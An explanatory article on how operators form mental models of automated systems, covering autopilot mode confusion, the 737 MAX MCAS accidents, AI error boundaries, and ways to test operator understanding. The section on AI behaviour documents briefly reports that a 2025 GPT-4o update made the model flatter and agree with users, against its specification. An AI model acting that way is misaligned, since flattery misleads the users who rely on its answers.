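Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies software safety, has argued that experts can review a formal specification if its writers design it for them. Zimmerman, Rodriguez and colleagues, including Leveson, report in *Making Formal Methods Practical* that in their experience human experts find the most significant errors and omissions. A tool can detect that two rules conflict or that no rule covers some situation, but only someone who knows aircraft can see that a complete and consistent set of rules would make an aircraft fly badly.

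They try to reduce "semantic distance", the effort of translating between the reviewer's mental model of a system and the specification. Their specification language resembles the diagrams that control engineers already use, describes only externally visible behaviour, and replaces formulas with tables. Each row of a table is a condition, each column is a combination of conditions, and the table is true if the system meets every condition in at least one column.

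Aerospace students with little knowledge of formal specification spent about eight person-months using the language to describe a vertical flight control system similar to the MD-11 airliner's. They found the specification easy to read in reasonable chunks, and much easier to review than the English document they had started from. But keeping an accurate mental model of the entire system was "a challenging, if not impossible, task". A companion paper looked at how this kind of formal model could reveal where a pilot might mistake the system's mode.

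Zimmerman and colleagues describe their own experience and did not count the errors that reviewers found with different notations, so their paper is weaker evidence than an experiment. It also conflicts with Siu's results less than it first appears. Leveson's ideal reviewers are experts in the system itself, whereas Siu's experts knew logic but were new to the game. In both cases, people had trouble considering everything the rules implied at once.

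A program called a model checker can take over that part of the work. It searches a model of the system's behaviour for any case that breaks a rule. If it finds one, it returns a counterexample, a step-by-step account of how the failure happens. In raw form, this is a long list of variables and values. *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues, 2023) tested a more readable version at the engineering company Bosch. The software names the components whose rules conflict, restates those rules in near-English, and shows the step where the system goes wrong and what should have happened.

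Thirteen engineers with some background in formal methods studied the raw output for an airbag system and later an explained counterexample for an electronic power steering system. Four fully identified the conflicting rules from the raw output, and nine did so from the explanation. The number who worked out a correct fix also rose from four to nine. This is encouraging because most of the engineers found the steering system difficult, while few said the same of the airbag system, and because the researchers had also highlighted the conflicting rules in the raw output. But the study had no control group, so practice on the airbag system may account for part of the gain. All 13 engineers also agreed that the explanation made them confident in their understanding, including the four who had only partly identified the conflicting rules.

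Kaleeswaran and colleagues also surveyed 41 Bosch engineers. Thirty-five thought formal verification would at least probably make systems safer, but 21 rated inconsistent specifications hard to identify. One safety engineer with expert knowledge of formal methods said that people often only think they have understood a formula.

With the Bosch software, the computer searches for a failure and the engineer only has to judge a single case. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* proposes a similar arrangement for writing specifications. The user labels example runs of a system as acceptable or unacceptable, and the software works out a rule that fits the labels.

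### Checking a plan and relying on a system

The two game experiments tested people who check rules before a system runs, which differs from an operator's task. A driver using cruise control only has to predict what the car will do on this road in the next few seconds, not every journey the rules allow. The driver also learns from watching the car how often it behaves well. Siu's participants had no such experience, and a wrong answer cost them only a little money. For reasons like these, Siu and colleagues do not claim that people would do equally badly at validating real robots. However, real specifications are much longer, and an operator may have to act within seconds.

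Neither experiment included a group that worked without the rules, so neither shows whether reading a specification is better than reading nothing. A single sentence from a specification can be valuable to an operator, such as a statement that the cruise control does not respond to stationary vehicles. But the experiments cast doubt on whether operators given the whole document can work out such consequences themselves, so someone else has to identify the important ones for them.

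### Behaviour documents and system cards

Developers of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, have no formal specification of everything their models should do. The nearest equivalents are texts in ordinary language, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, both of which are public. Developers also publish system cards, which report how a particular model performed in tests of its abilities and safety.

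A temporal-logic formula has exact consequences that readers overlook. A behaviour document is easier to read, but the model may not do what it describes. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* sets out how the company intends Claude to behave and warns that Claude might not always behave that way. Anthropic promises to be open about the differences, for example in its system cards.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives four reasons why the company's models do not fully match its document:

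- OpenAI usually writes the document for behaviour it expects up to three months ahead, so training may lag behind.
- Training can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with the document.
- Training cannot cover every situation that arises in use.
- A model may give the right answers in training for unintended reasons, and then behave differently in a new situation.

The document also covers only the model, while people use a product that adds layers such as memory and monitoring. OpenAI deliberately leaves out most details of how it produces the model's behaviour, so reading the document gives a user little structural understanding.

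In *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), OpenAI tested how closely its models follow its Model Spec, using 596 prompts that covered 225 points in the document and another model to grade the answers. GPT-4o complied on 72% of the prompts, GPT-5 Thinking on 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%. Guo and Wolfe caution against reading too much into the absolute scores, because the prompts are mostly simple and do not reflect how often each situation occurs. The older models were also at a disadvantage because OpenAI had changed the document after training them. An outside audit, *SpecEval* (2025), found that Anthropic's models followed their developer's document most closely, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaging 84%. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the figures are better evidence that models depart from their specifications than of how often they do so now.

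Users also cannot tell from an average which answers will depart from the document. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o more inclined to flatter and agree with its users, which *SpecEval* notes was contrary to the Model Spec. A user who relied on the document to predict how the updated model would respond to a bad idea could easily have been wrong. A system card comes closer to describing actual behaviour because it reports test results, but those results cover only the situations the testers chose.

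No published experiment seems to have tested whether reading a behaviour document or a system card helps people predict what a model will do. The closest is *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), which tested models' explanations of their own answers. Twenty-eight people predicted how GPT-4 would answer altered versions of a question, with and without its explanation. The explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Their accuracy rose from 61% to 63%, which could be due to chance.

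An explanation of one answer is very different from a general account of how a model should behave, so this result is only a hint. To test the question directly, researchers could give the Model Spec to one group of people but not to another, and ask both to predict a model's answers to prompts like those of Guo and Wolfe. They would need a separate score for prompts where the model departs from the document, because readers who just trusted the document could do well on the rest.

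## Working out what an operator needs to know

An operator cannot learn everything about a complex system, so whoever writes the training has to choose what to teach. Even one instrument can have many rules to choose from. The Boeing 737's autopilot has many modes, or settings for particular tasks such as holding an altitude. In *Explaining Sarter & Woods' Classical Results*, the psychologist Denis Javaux (1998) counted 44 rules for how four of these modes switch on and off, and estimated that the whole autopilot had more than a hundred. The operations manual was sometimes incomplete or wrong, so Javaux also had to question instructors and a maintenance engineer, and try things out in a simulator, to compile the list.

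One way to choose what to teach is to start from the events that training should prevent, such as automation surprises, in which a system does something its operator did not expect. In *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise*, Mauro attributes these surprises mainly to a poor mental model and poor information about what the system is currently doing. Mauro thinks pilots can do without the engineering details but must know how the system gets its information, what it controls and what its targets are. This is a sensible outline for a course, but it does not show which of the 44 rules a pilot can safely ignore.

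### Running the machine against the pilot's beliefs

Computer scientists have a more exact method. They describe the machine as a state machine, which lists the conditions it can be in and the events that move it from one to another, and the operator's beliefs as a second, smaller state machine. Then they feed the same events to both and look for a point where the two differ in a way that matters. Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, did this with a model checker because test pilots in a simulator can try only a few of the possible sequences of events.

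To represent the pilot, Rushby uses beliefs that a pilot could plausibly hold, taken from training materials or suggested by human-factors specialists. These beliefs can leave out most details of the machine, because an omission matters only if it leads the pilot to expect the wrong thing.

Rushby's example comes from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. One crew was flying level at 2,100 feet when it received clearance to climb to 5,000. The captain dialled in 5,000 feet, which armed a function called altitude capture. The autopilot stops the climb at the selected altitude only if this function is armed.

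The captain set a climb of about 2,000 feet per minute and, at 4,000 feet, switched to a mode that climbs at a constant airspeed. The capture stayed armed. Three seconds later, the aircraft was close enough to 5,000 feet for the autopilot to switch to its levelling-off mode, which disarmed the capture. A tenth of a second after that, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet per minute. This took the autopilot out of the levelling-off mode, and nothing remained to stop the climb. "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," the captain said as the aircraft passed its assigned altitude. The captain pressed the altitude-hold button, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

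In fact the capture had armed. The captain's mental model had no room for what happened next.

Rushby's version of the autopilot has two parts: its current mode (climb at a set vertical speed, climb at a set airspeed, level off, or hold altitude) and whether the capture is armed. The pilot's model has only one part, a belief about whether the climb has a limit. Pressing the capture button turns the limit on or off, and reaching the selected altitude turns it off. The pilot's belief is correct as long as

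$$\text{limit believed} \iff (\text{capture armed} \;\lor\; \text{mode} = \text{level off}),$$

where ∨ means "or". The model checker found a sequence that breaks this condition in 0.24 seconds:

| Event | Autopilot mode | Capture armed? | Does the pilot expect the climb to stop? | Will it stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Vertical speed | No | No | No |
| Pilot presses the capture button | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
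| Aircraft nears the altitude | Level off | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot selects vertical speed | Vertical speed | No | Yes | **No** |

In the third row, the pilot misunderstands the machine but still expects the right outcome, so the error does no harm until the pilot uses a control.

Nancy Leveson and Everett Palmer had already found this trap by examining a specification by hand, and had proposed keeping the capture armed until the aircraft is holding its new altitude. When Rushby added their repair, the checker found that a pilot who pressed altitude hold during the climb would now cancel the capture without expecting to. Rushby changed the design so that altitude hold only suspends the capture. The checker then found another surprise, in which pressing the capture button a second time during levelling off disarmed the capture but the aircraft levelled off anyway. Rushby made the autopilot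 ignore the button at that stage. On the next run, the checker went through all seven states the design could reach and found no mismatch.

He also modelled a pilot who sometimes misremembers whether the capture is armed. A light that shows when it is armed solved the problem, as long as the pilot looked at it before every action.

Rushby does not claim that his model matches the real MD-88. It also leaves out pilots who are too busy to think or who recall the wrong model under pressure. But the method is directly useful for training. An airline could check its own manual against the machine in the same way, or check the model that pilots learned on one aircraft against another aircraft to find out what a conversion course must cover.

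### How small the model can be

A trainer could correct the pilot's mental model without any change to the autopilot. In *On abstractions and simplifications in the design of human-automation interfaces*, Heymann and Degani propose a formal procedure for generating both displays and user manuals. The procedure merges as many of the machine's states as possible while still allowing the user to operate it correctly. Two states can be merged if the user doesn't need to tell them apart, either now or after any later events.

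Rushby's original autopilot has eight states, because each of the four modes can occur with the capture armed or disarmed. A pilot who only wants to know whether the climb will stop needs four:

- *No limit.* The capture is off and the aircraft is not levelling off.
- *Limit set.* The capture is armed, and the pilot can change the climb mode freely.
- *Levelling off.* The climb will stop, but choosing any other mode removes the limit.
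- *Levelling off, with the capture armed again.* The pilot has pressed the capture button during levelling off, so the limit survives a change of mode.

The pilot in Rushby's example had only the first two. Most of what the pilot lacked is one short rule: once the aircraft starts to level off, entering a new climb mode cancels the level-off.

That sentence would probably not have stopped the captain from turning the wheel, because nobody can read a display in a tenth of a second. Only a different design would have helped at that moment. But the sentence could have prompted the captain to check the display afterwards, with nearly 1,000 feet still to climb.

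Some mismatches are also harmless. Byrnes and Sturton, in *Evaluating a Specification for its Support of Mode Awareness*, searched the international standard for adaptive cruise control for points where a driver could lose track of the mode, and found 116. They wrote a table of what a driver would do in each mode, given the traffic and the driver's goal. For each point of confusion, they calculated whether acting on the wrong mode for 1.5 seconds could cause a crash that a driver who knew the mode would have avoided, and found that it could in 62 of the 116. The figure depends on their assumptions, such as starting the cars only 4.5 metres apart, and a particular car may settle questions that the standard leaves open.

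Their table shows which of the standard's seven modes a driver has to tell apart. In the table, a driver who is going straight on when the car in front slows down does nothing if the system is following that car, and brakes in every other mode in which this can happen. This driver only has to know whether the system is following the car in front. A driver who is changing lanes when the car in front slows has to know instead whether the system is controlling the speed. If it is, the driver brakes, and otherwise just releases the accelerator.

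### What experience removes

An operator who starts with a correct model of a system may not keep it over years of use. In the early 1990s, Nadine Sarter and David Woods documented gaps in skilled pilots' knowledge of the autopilot. To explain these gaps, Javaux proposed that memory simplifies rules in two ways.

Operators forget a condition of a rule when that condition is almost always met. Pressing the altitude-hold switch on the 737 makes the autopilot hold the current altitude, unless it is already following the radio beam that guides the aircraft down to the runway. Pilots use the switch several times in a normal flight but hardly ever while the autopilot is following the beam, so they remember only that the switch works. When the exception arises, some pilots press the switch again and again. To hold the altitude, they would have to disconnect the autopilot, turn off both of the displays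 that give steering guidance, re-engage the autopilot and then press the switch.

Operators also fill gaps in their memory by borrowing rules from similar cases. After a pilot abandons a landing, the autopilot climbs in go-around mode and normally levels off at the selected altitude. It does so only if that altitude was more than 1,000 feet above the aircraft when the go-around began, and if the trim of the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, is suitable for flying with a single autopilot. Pilots have little chance to learn about these conditions, because go-arounds are rare and both conditions are usually met. Some pilots assume that go-around mode levels off regardless of these conditions, as the ordinary climbing modes do. If either condition is not met, the aircraft climbs through the selected altitude.

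Training can also leave gaps in what operators know about a system. Pilots usually practised rejected take-offs at high speed, where pulling back the thrust levers also disengages the automatic throttle. Below 64 knots, the automatic throttle stays engaged and pushes the levers forward again if the pilot lets go.

Javaux's evidence is preliminary. He relied on instructors to estimate how often each condition occurs, and he mostly explained known errors, although instructors confirmed several that he had predicted. If he is right, operators most need to be taught, and retaught, the exceptions they seldom meet. To find these exceptions, Rushby suggests simplifying the training manual's model as Javaux describes, then checking the result against the machine. Any surprise this reveals shows which forgotten condition is dangerous.

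Javaux also argues that when a condition that is nearly always true becomes false, the display should make the change conspicuous and never signal it only by removing a message. On the MD-88, the only sign that the pilot could now accidentally cancel the levelling off was that the word ALT disappeared from a small window.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Sometimes a manufacturer does not tell operators a fact because it expects them to cope without it. The Boeing 737 MAX had a new function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that moved the stabiliser to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, also killing everyone aboard.

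PBS's *Inadequate training contributed to Boeing crash in Indonesia, report finds* says Indonesian investigators found that MCAS had acted on false readings from a single sensor, and that neither the flight manual nor the crew's training mentioned MCAS. Boeing left it out because, according to Flying, the company assumed that pilots would easily recognise an MCAS fault as runaway trim, a familiar failure in which the stabiliser moves when it should not. Pilots already had a procedure for runaway trim, which included switching off the electric motor that moves the stabiliser.

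Boeing in effect judged that a smaller mental model would be enough. That judgement had some basis, since a pilot can switch off the stabiliser's motor without knowing why the stabiliser is moving. But it also assumed that pilots would recognise the failure from what they saw and heard in the cockpit. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) examined this assumption and called for changes in how manufacturers test it. The accident crews faced several alerts at once, and these did not prompt them to carry out the right procedure immediately. Aerospace America reported that Boeing had not tested how pilots would respond to all of those alerts together.

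The Indonesian final report, as quoted by The Independent, concluded that the lack of information about MCAS made it difficult for the crew to diagnose the problem and apply the right procedure. A fault in MCAS also differs from a simple runaway because MCAS stopped when the pilot used the trim switches and started again a few seconds later. A pilot who had never heard of MCAS could easily think the problem had gone away.

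Two other flights suggest limits to how much knowing about MCAS could help. The same Lion Air aircraft had the same fault the day before the crash. That crew had no information about MCAS either, but a third pilot travelling on the flight deck helped them deal with the fault, and they landed safely. So a crew could survive without the knowledge, at least with an extra person free to look for the cause.

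By the time of the Ethiopian crash, Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration had told airlines what a faulty sensor could do and which procedure to use. According to the Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report, the crew did switch off the motor, but then could not move the stabiliser by hand. The motor later came back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Knowing the right action was not enough once the aircraft was in a state where that action no longer worked easily. The Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors for the Lion Air crash (Molloy, 2019, *Lion Air Flight 610*), and better training would have removed only some of them.

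Pilots needed to know that MCAS, which was separate from the autopilot, could move the stabiliser repeatedly, that one faulty sensor could trigger it along with a burst of unrelated warnings, and that they had to act before the aircraft was badly out of trim. Training could leave out how MCAS calculated its commands.

### Systems that learn from data

The methods described so far need a list of the machine's states. A system that learns from data has no such list short enough to use. A program that predicts which patients will soon return to hospital, for example, does not follow rules that engineers wrote one by one, and its failures seldom correspond to a mode.

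The operator can still learn where the system tends to be wrong. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, call this the error boundary. They define it as a function that takes a case *x* and the system's output *h*(*x*) and returns whether the output is correct:

$$f : (x, h(x)) \rightarrow \{\text{true}, \text{false}\}$$

The operator's mental model is a guess at this function, based on the features of the case that the operator can see. These may not be the features the system uses. A doctor may know that a patient skips their tablets, while the program has the latest test results. Failures that follow a strict pattern in the program's data may therefore look random to the doctor.

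To find out which boundaries people can learn, Bansal and colleagues built a game about a factory line. An AI called Marvin recommended whether to label each object as defective. The player could accept the recommendation or press a button to get the right answer. Accepting a right recommendation earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16, and pressing the button earned nothing. The game chose the defective objects at random, so players could not learn to do the task themselves and could earn money only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

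The players did learn, but with setbacks. In one game, Marvin was wrong about every small circle. One player learned to distrust small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones and learned to distrust those too. The player then made another mistake on a red one before working out that colour was irrelevant.

The researchers hired 25 people for each version of the game and discarded the results of the lowest-scoring quarter. Players scored higher when a single pattern described the system's errors, such as "red and square", than when there were two, such as "red and square, or small and circle". They scored lower when the objects had more visible features. But adding a condition to a single pattern raised scores, because the system then made errors on fewer objects. An operator may therefore do better with an error boundary that takes longer to describe if it makes failures rarer.

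How consistently Marvin's errors followed the pattern also mattered. When Marvin was wrong about only 85% or 70% of the objects that fitted the pattern, but never about the others, players still improved over time. But when it was wrong about 85% of the objects that fitted and 15% of those that did not, the share of players making the best choice stayed close to 50%.

This last result may exaggerate how hard the boundary was to see. Accepting Marvin's advice on an object outside the pattern earned 4 cents in the other versions, but here it earned an average of only 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent. Players had much less reason to find the pattern, since they gave up little by always pressing the button. But in real work, too, a good recommendation often brings a small gain and a bad one a large loss.

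Bansal and colleagues conclude that developers choosing between two equally accurate models should prefer the one whose errors are easier to learn, and should sometimes give up a little accuracy for such a model. Their experiments used simple shapes and instant feedback, whereas a doctor may not find out for a month whether a prediction was wrong. *Navigating AI Errors* (July 2026) notes that little research has yet compared different patterns of AI errors.

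### From decisions to a syllabus

These methods suggest a procedure that a trainer can follow with or without a model checker:

1. List the decisions the operator makes about the system, including the decision to leave it alone.
2. For each decision, list the facts that would change it. Ask instructors, maintenance staff and experienced users as well as reading the manual. Leave out any fact that changes no decision.
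3. For each fact, write down the cue that tells the operator it applies now. If there is no cue, or it comes too late, training will not be enough, and the system needs a better display, a different design or a rule that avoids the situation.
4. Suppose that the operator forgets the fact, or replaces it with the rule for a similar case. Give the most practice to facts that are rare in service and costly to forget.

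The table applies the first three steps to systems described above. The doctor's row uses an invented error boundary.

| Decision | Fact that changes it | Cue |
|---|---|---|
| Driver: brake, or leave it to the cruise control | It ignores stationary vehicles | A queue ahead, or the car in front swerving out of the lane |
| Driver: stop watching while held behind a stationary car | The system goes into standby after a set time | None, unless the display shows the change |
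| Pilot: change the rate of climb near the selected altitude | A new mode cancels the levelling off | A word disappears from a small window |
| Doctor: accept a prediction about a patient | The program is often wrong about older patients with high blood pressure | Age and blood pressure on the chart |

The driver's first row is easy to teach because the driver can see the cue on the road. The next two rows are mainly problems for the designer. The doctor's row can be taught only if someone has tested the program on enough patients to find the pattern, and operators can rarely do that testing themselves.

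General-purpose AI, such as chatbots and coding agents, is the hardest case for this procedure because nobody can write a complete list of where it fails. *Rethink Your Mental Model in the Age of Generative AI* (Saßmannshausen and Wagener, 2026) describes such systems as jagged: they do better than people at some tasks and fail at others, often for no visible reason. It argues that picturing them as either conventional machines or human colleagues is a mistake. By the standards of Bansal's experiments, the boundary between what the system gets right and wrong is about as hard to learn as it could be, because the cases have countless features and errors occur on both sides of any line a user might draw. The boundary also changes when the developer updates the model.

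This is a good reason not to promise operators a full account of where the AI will make errors, but part of the procedure still works. A coding agent has ordinary settings and permissions, such as which files it can read and whether it must ask before it runs a command. These can be listed, and they change what a sensible user does. To prepare operators for wrong answers, the trainer can start from the decision instead of the AI, and ask what harm a wrong answer would do and how the operator could detect one before acting on it. For example, a programmer can run the tests, and a lawyer can look up the case that the chatbot cited.

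## Testing what operators understand

After deciding which facts operators need, a trainer tests whether they know those facts and can use them. Researchers test this by giving people a task that depends on their mental model, such as answering questions, drawing a diagram or predicting what the system will do. *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy, 2026) reviewed 88 studies of people's mental models of AI systems. It found that the choice of task depended more on the kind of system and the habits of each research community than on any theory of what a mental model is. This was especially true of studies of driver assistance and of AI that explains its outputs.

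As a result, the findings are hard to compare. Some studies tested what people knew about one system, while others explored popular beliefs about a whole class of systems. Some assumed that people think about what an AI does or how it works, while others assumed that people compare it to something familiar or treat it as a person. Sanchez and colleagues add in their later workshop paper that each method makes different assumptions about what counts as a mental model. Researchers who tested the same driver with a quiz, a drawing and a set of predictions could therefore reach different conclusions about what the driver understands.

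### Asking operators what they know

A quiz is cheap, quick to mark and good at finding facts that operators don't know. A driver who doesn't know that the cruise control ignores stationary vehicles will get a question about it wrong. But a right answer shows only that the driver recognises the fact, not that they will think of it when they see a queue of stopped cars ahead.

Questions about realistic situations are closer to what operators do on the job. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *How to Assess AI Literacy*, asked teachers in Taiwan which of four tasks called for a high "temperature", a setting that makes a chatbot's answers more varied. Verí (2026), in *Beyond AI Literacy*, reports that people's scores on *GLAT* (2024), a multiple-choice test of knowledge about generative AI, were a better predictor of how well they did on tasks with AI than their ratings of their own skill.

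Interviewing operators, or asking them to think aloud while they work, can uncover false beliefs that a quiz misses because its author didn't think to ask about them. *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), a guide to these methods, suggests asking people whether they can imagine circumstances in which the software would give wrong answers. That may be the most useful question to ask someone who has to supervise the software.

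Interviews take a long time to analyse, though, and depend on the interviewer's skill. They also favour people who can put their knowledge into words. A passenger may learn to brace before the cruise control lurches without being able to explain how they know it is coming. The guide cites 1988 research by Berry and Broadbent, in which people could run a simulated industrial process well even though their understanding of it was limited or wrong.

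In a teach-back, the operator explains the system in their own words and the trainer compares the result with an expert's explanation. The guide shows how to score a teach-back about ordinary cruise control. The expert's explanation contains six statements, one of which is that the control unit calculates the car's speed. The score is the share of these six statements that the operator also makes.

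Scoring a teach-back against an expert's explanation measures completeness but treats every statement as equally important. The expert mentions a magnet on the drive shaft and a motor connected to the accelerator, but not when the system fails, so a driver could score 100% without knowing when to brake. A trainer would do better to give marks only for facts that change a decision. Explaining a system also helps people learn it, which makes a teach-back a good exercise. It is an awkward test for the same reason, because operators may know more at the end than at the start.

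Asking operators to draw a system shows which parts they think are connected. If someone had asked the officers of the Royal Majesty to sketch the inputs to their position alarm, they would probably have drawn the satellites on one side and the ship's compass and speed sensor on the other. A trainer could then have asked how the sketch would change if the satellite signal disappeared. Card sorting, in which people group concepts by how similar they seem, reveals less because it doesn't show how people think one thing affects another.

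In a 2002 study by St-Cyr and Burns, the quality of people's diagrams did not match how well they predicted what the system would do. The guide cites this study and therefore recommends using more than one method.

### Predicting unseen cases

The most direct test of intuitive understanding is to show operators new cases and ask what the system will do. If operators had already seen the cases, the test would measure memory. The cases must also include failures, because a good mental model covers a system's limits, according to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019). Without failures, an operator who always expected the system to work would get a perfect score.

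Suppose a trainer shows an operator 40 short films of traffic, each of which stops just before the cruise control has to react. The system will fail in 20 of these cases and cope in the other 20. The operator predicts failure in 14 of the first 20 and 4 of the second. The hit rate is 14/20 = 0.70 and the false-alarm rate is 4/20 = 0.20, so the operator's sensitivity is

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(0.70) - \Phi^{-1}(0.20) \approx 0.524 - (-0.842) \approx 1.37.$$

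Another operator gets full marks on a quiz about the system's limits, and would pass if the quiz were the only test. But this operator predicts failure in 8 of the 20 cases where the system fails and 8 of the 20 where it works. Both rates are 0.40, so the sensitivity is zero. The operator can state that the system does not respond to stationary vehicles, but may not recognise the danger when the car in front swerves out of the lane and reveals one. They may be predicting failure whenever the traffic looks busy.

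Forty cases measure an operator's sensitivity only roughly. By the usual approximation, the 95% confidence interval for the first operator's sensitivity runs from about 0.5 to 2.2. That is enough to distinguish this operator from someone who is guessing, but not from a colleague who scores 0.9. A class average is more precise, so the test is better suited to evaluating a course than to ranking the people who took it.

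Failures are also much rarer in service than in the test. If the system failed in 10 of 1,000 real cases, an operator with the same hit and false-alarm rates would predict failure in 7 of those 10 and in 198 of the other 990. Only about 3% of the predicted failures would be real. The predictions could still be useful if checks are quick, because the operator would catch 70% of the failures by checking about a fifth of the cases. If each check means stopping a production line, the operator would have to be much more selective.

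The trainer also has to choose the cases carefully, because people can learn to spot obvious failures without learning much about the system. Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026) asked people to answer questions about foreign speech using a machine translation, which they could accept or replace by requesting a professional one (*Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*). With practice, people got better at judging where the machine was likely to be wrong, especially if they knew some of the original language. Seeing a transcript of the speech also helped. But they relied mainly on surface signs of error, which may be missing from a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning.

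One remedy is to test operators on pairs of cases that look alike but end differently. For the cruise control, two films could show the same lorry ahead, stationary in one and moving slowly in the other. An operator who judges by how dangerous the road looks will give the same answer for both.

An operator may predict a system's action correctly for the wrong reason, and that reasoning will fail in some other case. *Measures for explainable AI* recommends asking people how confident they are in each prediction and why they made it. It describes experiments in which people watched a replay of two AI agents playing a strategy game. The researchers paused the replay every few moves and asked people to predict an agent's next action. Afterwards, people described what the agent had actually done and explained their prediction.

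A classroom test of how well operators predict the system's behavior cannot show whether they will act on those predictions on the road, or react in time. Trainers have to measure reliance itself to find that out.

### Felt and real understanding

Operators' own ratings of how well they understand a system are unreliable, though much easier to collect than test results. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed why in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. People first learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zips and can openers. They wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism and read an expert's explanation. Then they rated themselves again.

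People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain how something worked than they had before. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the *illusion of explanatory depth*. It was larger for mechanisms than for film plots, facts such as capital cities, or procedures such as cooking pasta. Researchers have found it in both novices and experts. *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees* (Körner, Schütz and Petersen, 2024) found it again for devices in three studies with 607 people in total.

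*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people may answer a question about how a device works as if it were about how to use it. For example, someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to connect a phone to a wireless speaker wants instructions, not an account of radio waves. An operator who runs a system every day could therefore honestly report a deep understanding of it when they have only functional understanding.

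Operators who have just finished a course may be especially poor judges of their own understanding. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* warns that people are particularly likely to overestimate how much they understand just after something has been explained to them. A trainer who uses an end-of-course form to ask "Did you understand the training?" will collect these judgements. If the trainer wants ratings at all, it is better to ask for them after the operators have tried to explain the system.

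AI explanations can have a similar effect. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) describes an experiment by Mark Steyvers and colleagues with 301 participants. Longer explanations from a language model made people more confident in its answers but no better at telling which were right. The experiment with GPT-4's explanations of its own answers had a similar result. Neither experiment asked people to rate their understanding of the model before and after explaining it, so neither exactly matches Rozenblit and Keil's.

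The effect is not inevitable. Koch also cites work by Moritz von Zahn and colleagues in which explanations helped people better judge what they knew and what to delegate to the AI, when the explanations made clear how the model's reasoning differed from people's reasoning.

### Whether knowing about AI improves self-assessment

In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) found signs that people who know more about AI are worse at judging their own work with it. They gave 246 people 20 logic problems from a law-school admission test and let them use ChatGPT. Participants solved 13.0 problems on average, about three more than people without AI in an earlier study, but thought they had solved 16.5. Those who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly tended to overestimate their scores slightly more (correlation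 0.21). A second study with 452 people had similar results.

In Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, suggests that AI literacy may be too technical to help people work well with AI. The results do not establish this, because participants rated their own AI literacy in a questionnaire. People who overrate their knowledge of AI may also overrate their scores, so the correlation between AI literacy and overestimation could appear even if real knowledge of AI made no difference.

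Other studies suggest that such ratings are a very poor measure of what people know. Verí combined three comparisons of self-rated and tested AI literacy, covering 2,765 people, and found an average correlation of 0.055. The 95% confidence interval, from −0.047 to 0.156, includes zero. In one of the three studies, two different tests of AI knowledge correlated at 0.58, so the tests were not just measuring noise. All three studies came from one research programme, but Zhang and colleagues also found low correlations among 288 teachers. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), students' self-ratings predicted neither how they managed their use of AI nor how well they did on a science task.

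Participants in Fernandes's study may have overestimated their own scores partly because they overestimated ChatGPT. After the test, they guessed on average that ChatGPT alone would have solved 17.7 of the problems. It must have solved fewer than 14, because the median participant solved 14 and slightly more than half of participants beat its score. Most said they had relied heavily on ChatGPT, often by pasting in the questions. If they believed it was nearly always right, they had reason to expect a high score. A prediction test that included some problems ChatGPT got wrong could have revealed this belief.

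People who rated their technical understanding higher were also no better or worse at sensing which of their individual answers were right. Researchers don't yet know whether people with more *tested* knowledge judge their own performance more accurately, but they could find out by repeating the experiment with a test such as GLAT in place of the questionnaire.

Operators weigh a system's ability against their own. Koch cites a study of 249 people by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, in which those who overestimated their own competence tended to reject good advice from an AI. An overconfident operator can therefore predict a system's behaviour well and still rely on it too little. Asking operators to estimate their score on each test before showing them the real one would reveal this overconfidence with almost no extra effort.

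### When to test

A minimal plan needs a short quiz on the facts that are dangerous to forget and a prediction test in which operators state their confidence and give a reason for each answer. A good quiz score should not make up for a poor prediction score. Verí proposes a similar rule for people who use AI at work, but nobody has yet shown that the rule selects better users.

The trainer can begin by interviewing ten or twelve operators, the number that *Measures for explainable AI* considers enough for the slower methods. Their mistaken beliefs will suggest questions for the quiz and cases for the prediction test. The trainer then tests operators at four points:

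1. *Before training.* This shows what operators already know and which false beliefs the course has to correct. Without it, nobody can tell whether a good score afterwards owes anything to the course.
2. *Straight after training.* The cases should be new but similar in kind and difficulty. Practice at the test can raise scores too, so if possible a second group should take both tests before starting the course.
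3. *Some weeks later.* By then, operators have used the system and may have forgotten the exceptions they seldom meet. The test should include plenty of these.
4. *After each change to the system.* The trainer first runs the old cases through the new version to find out which results have changed. Operators who still predict the old behaviour in those cases need retraining, however well they did before.

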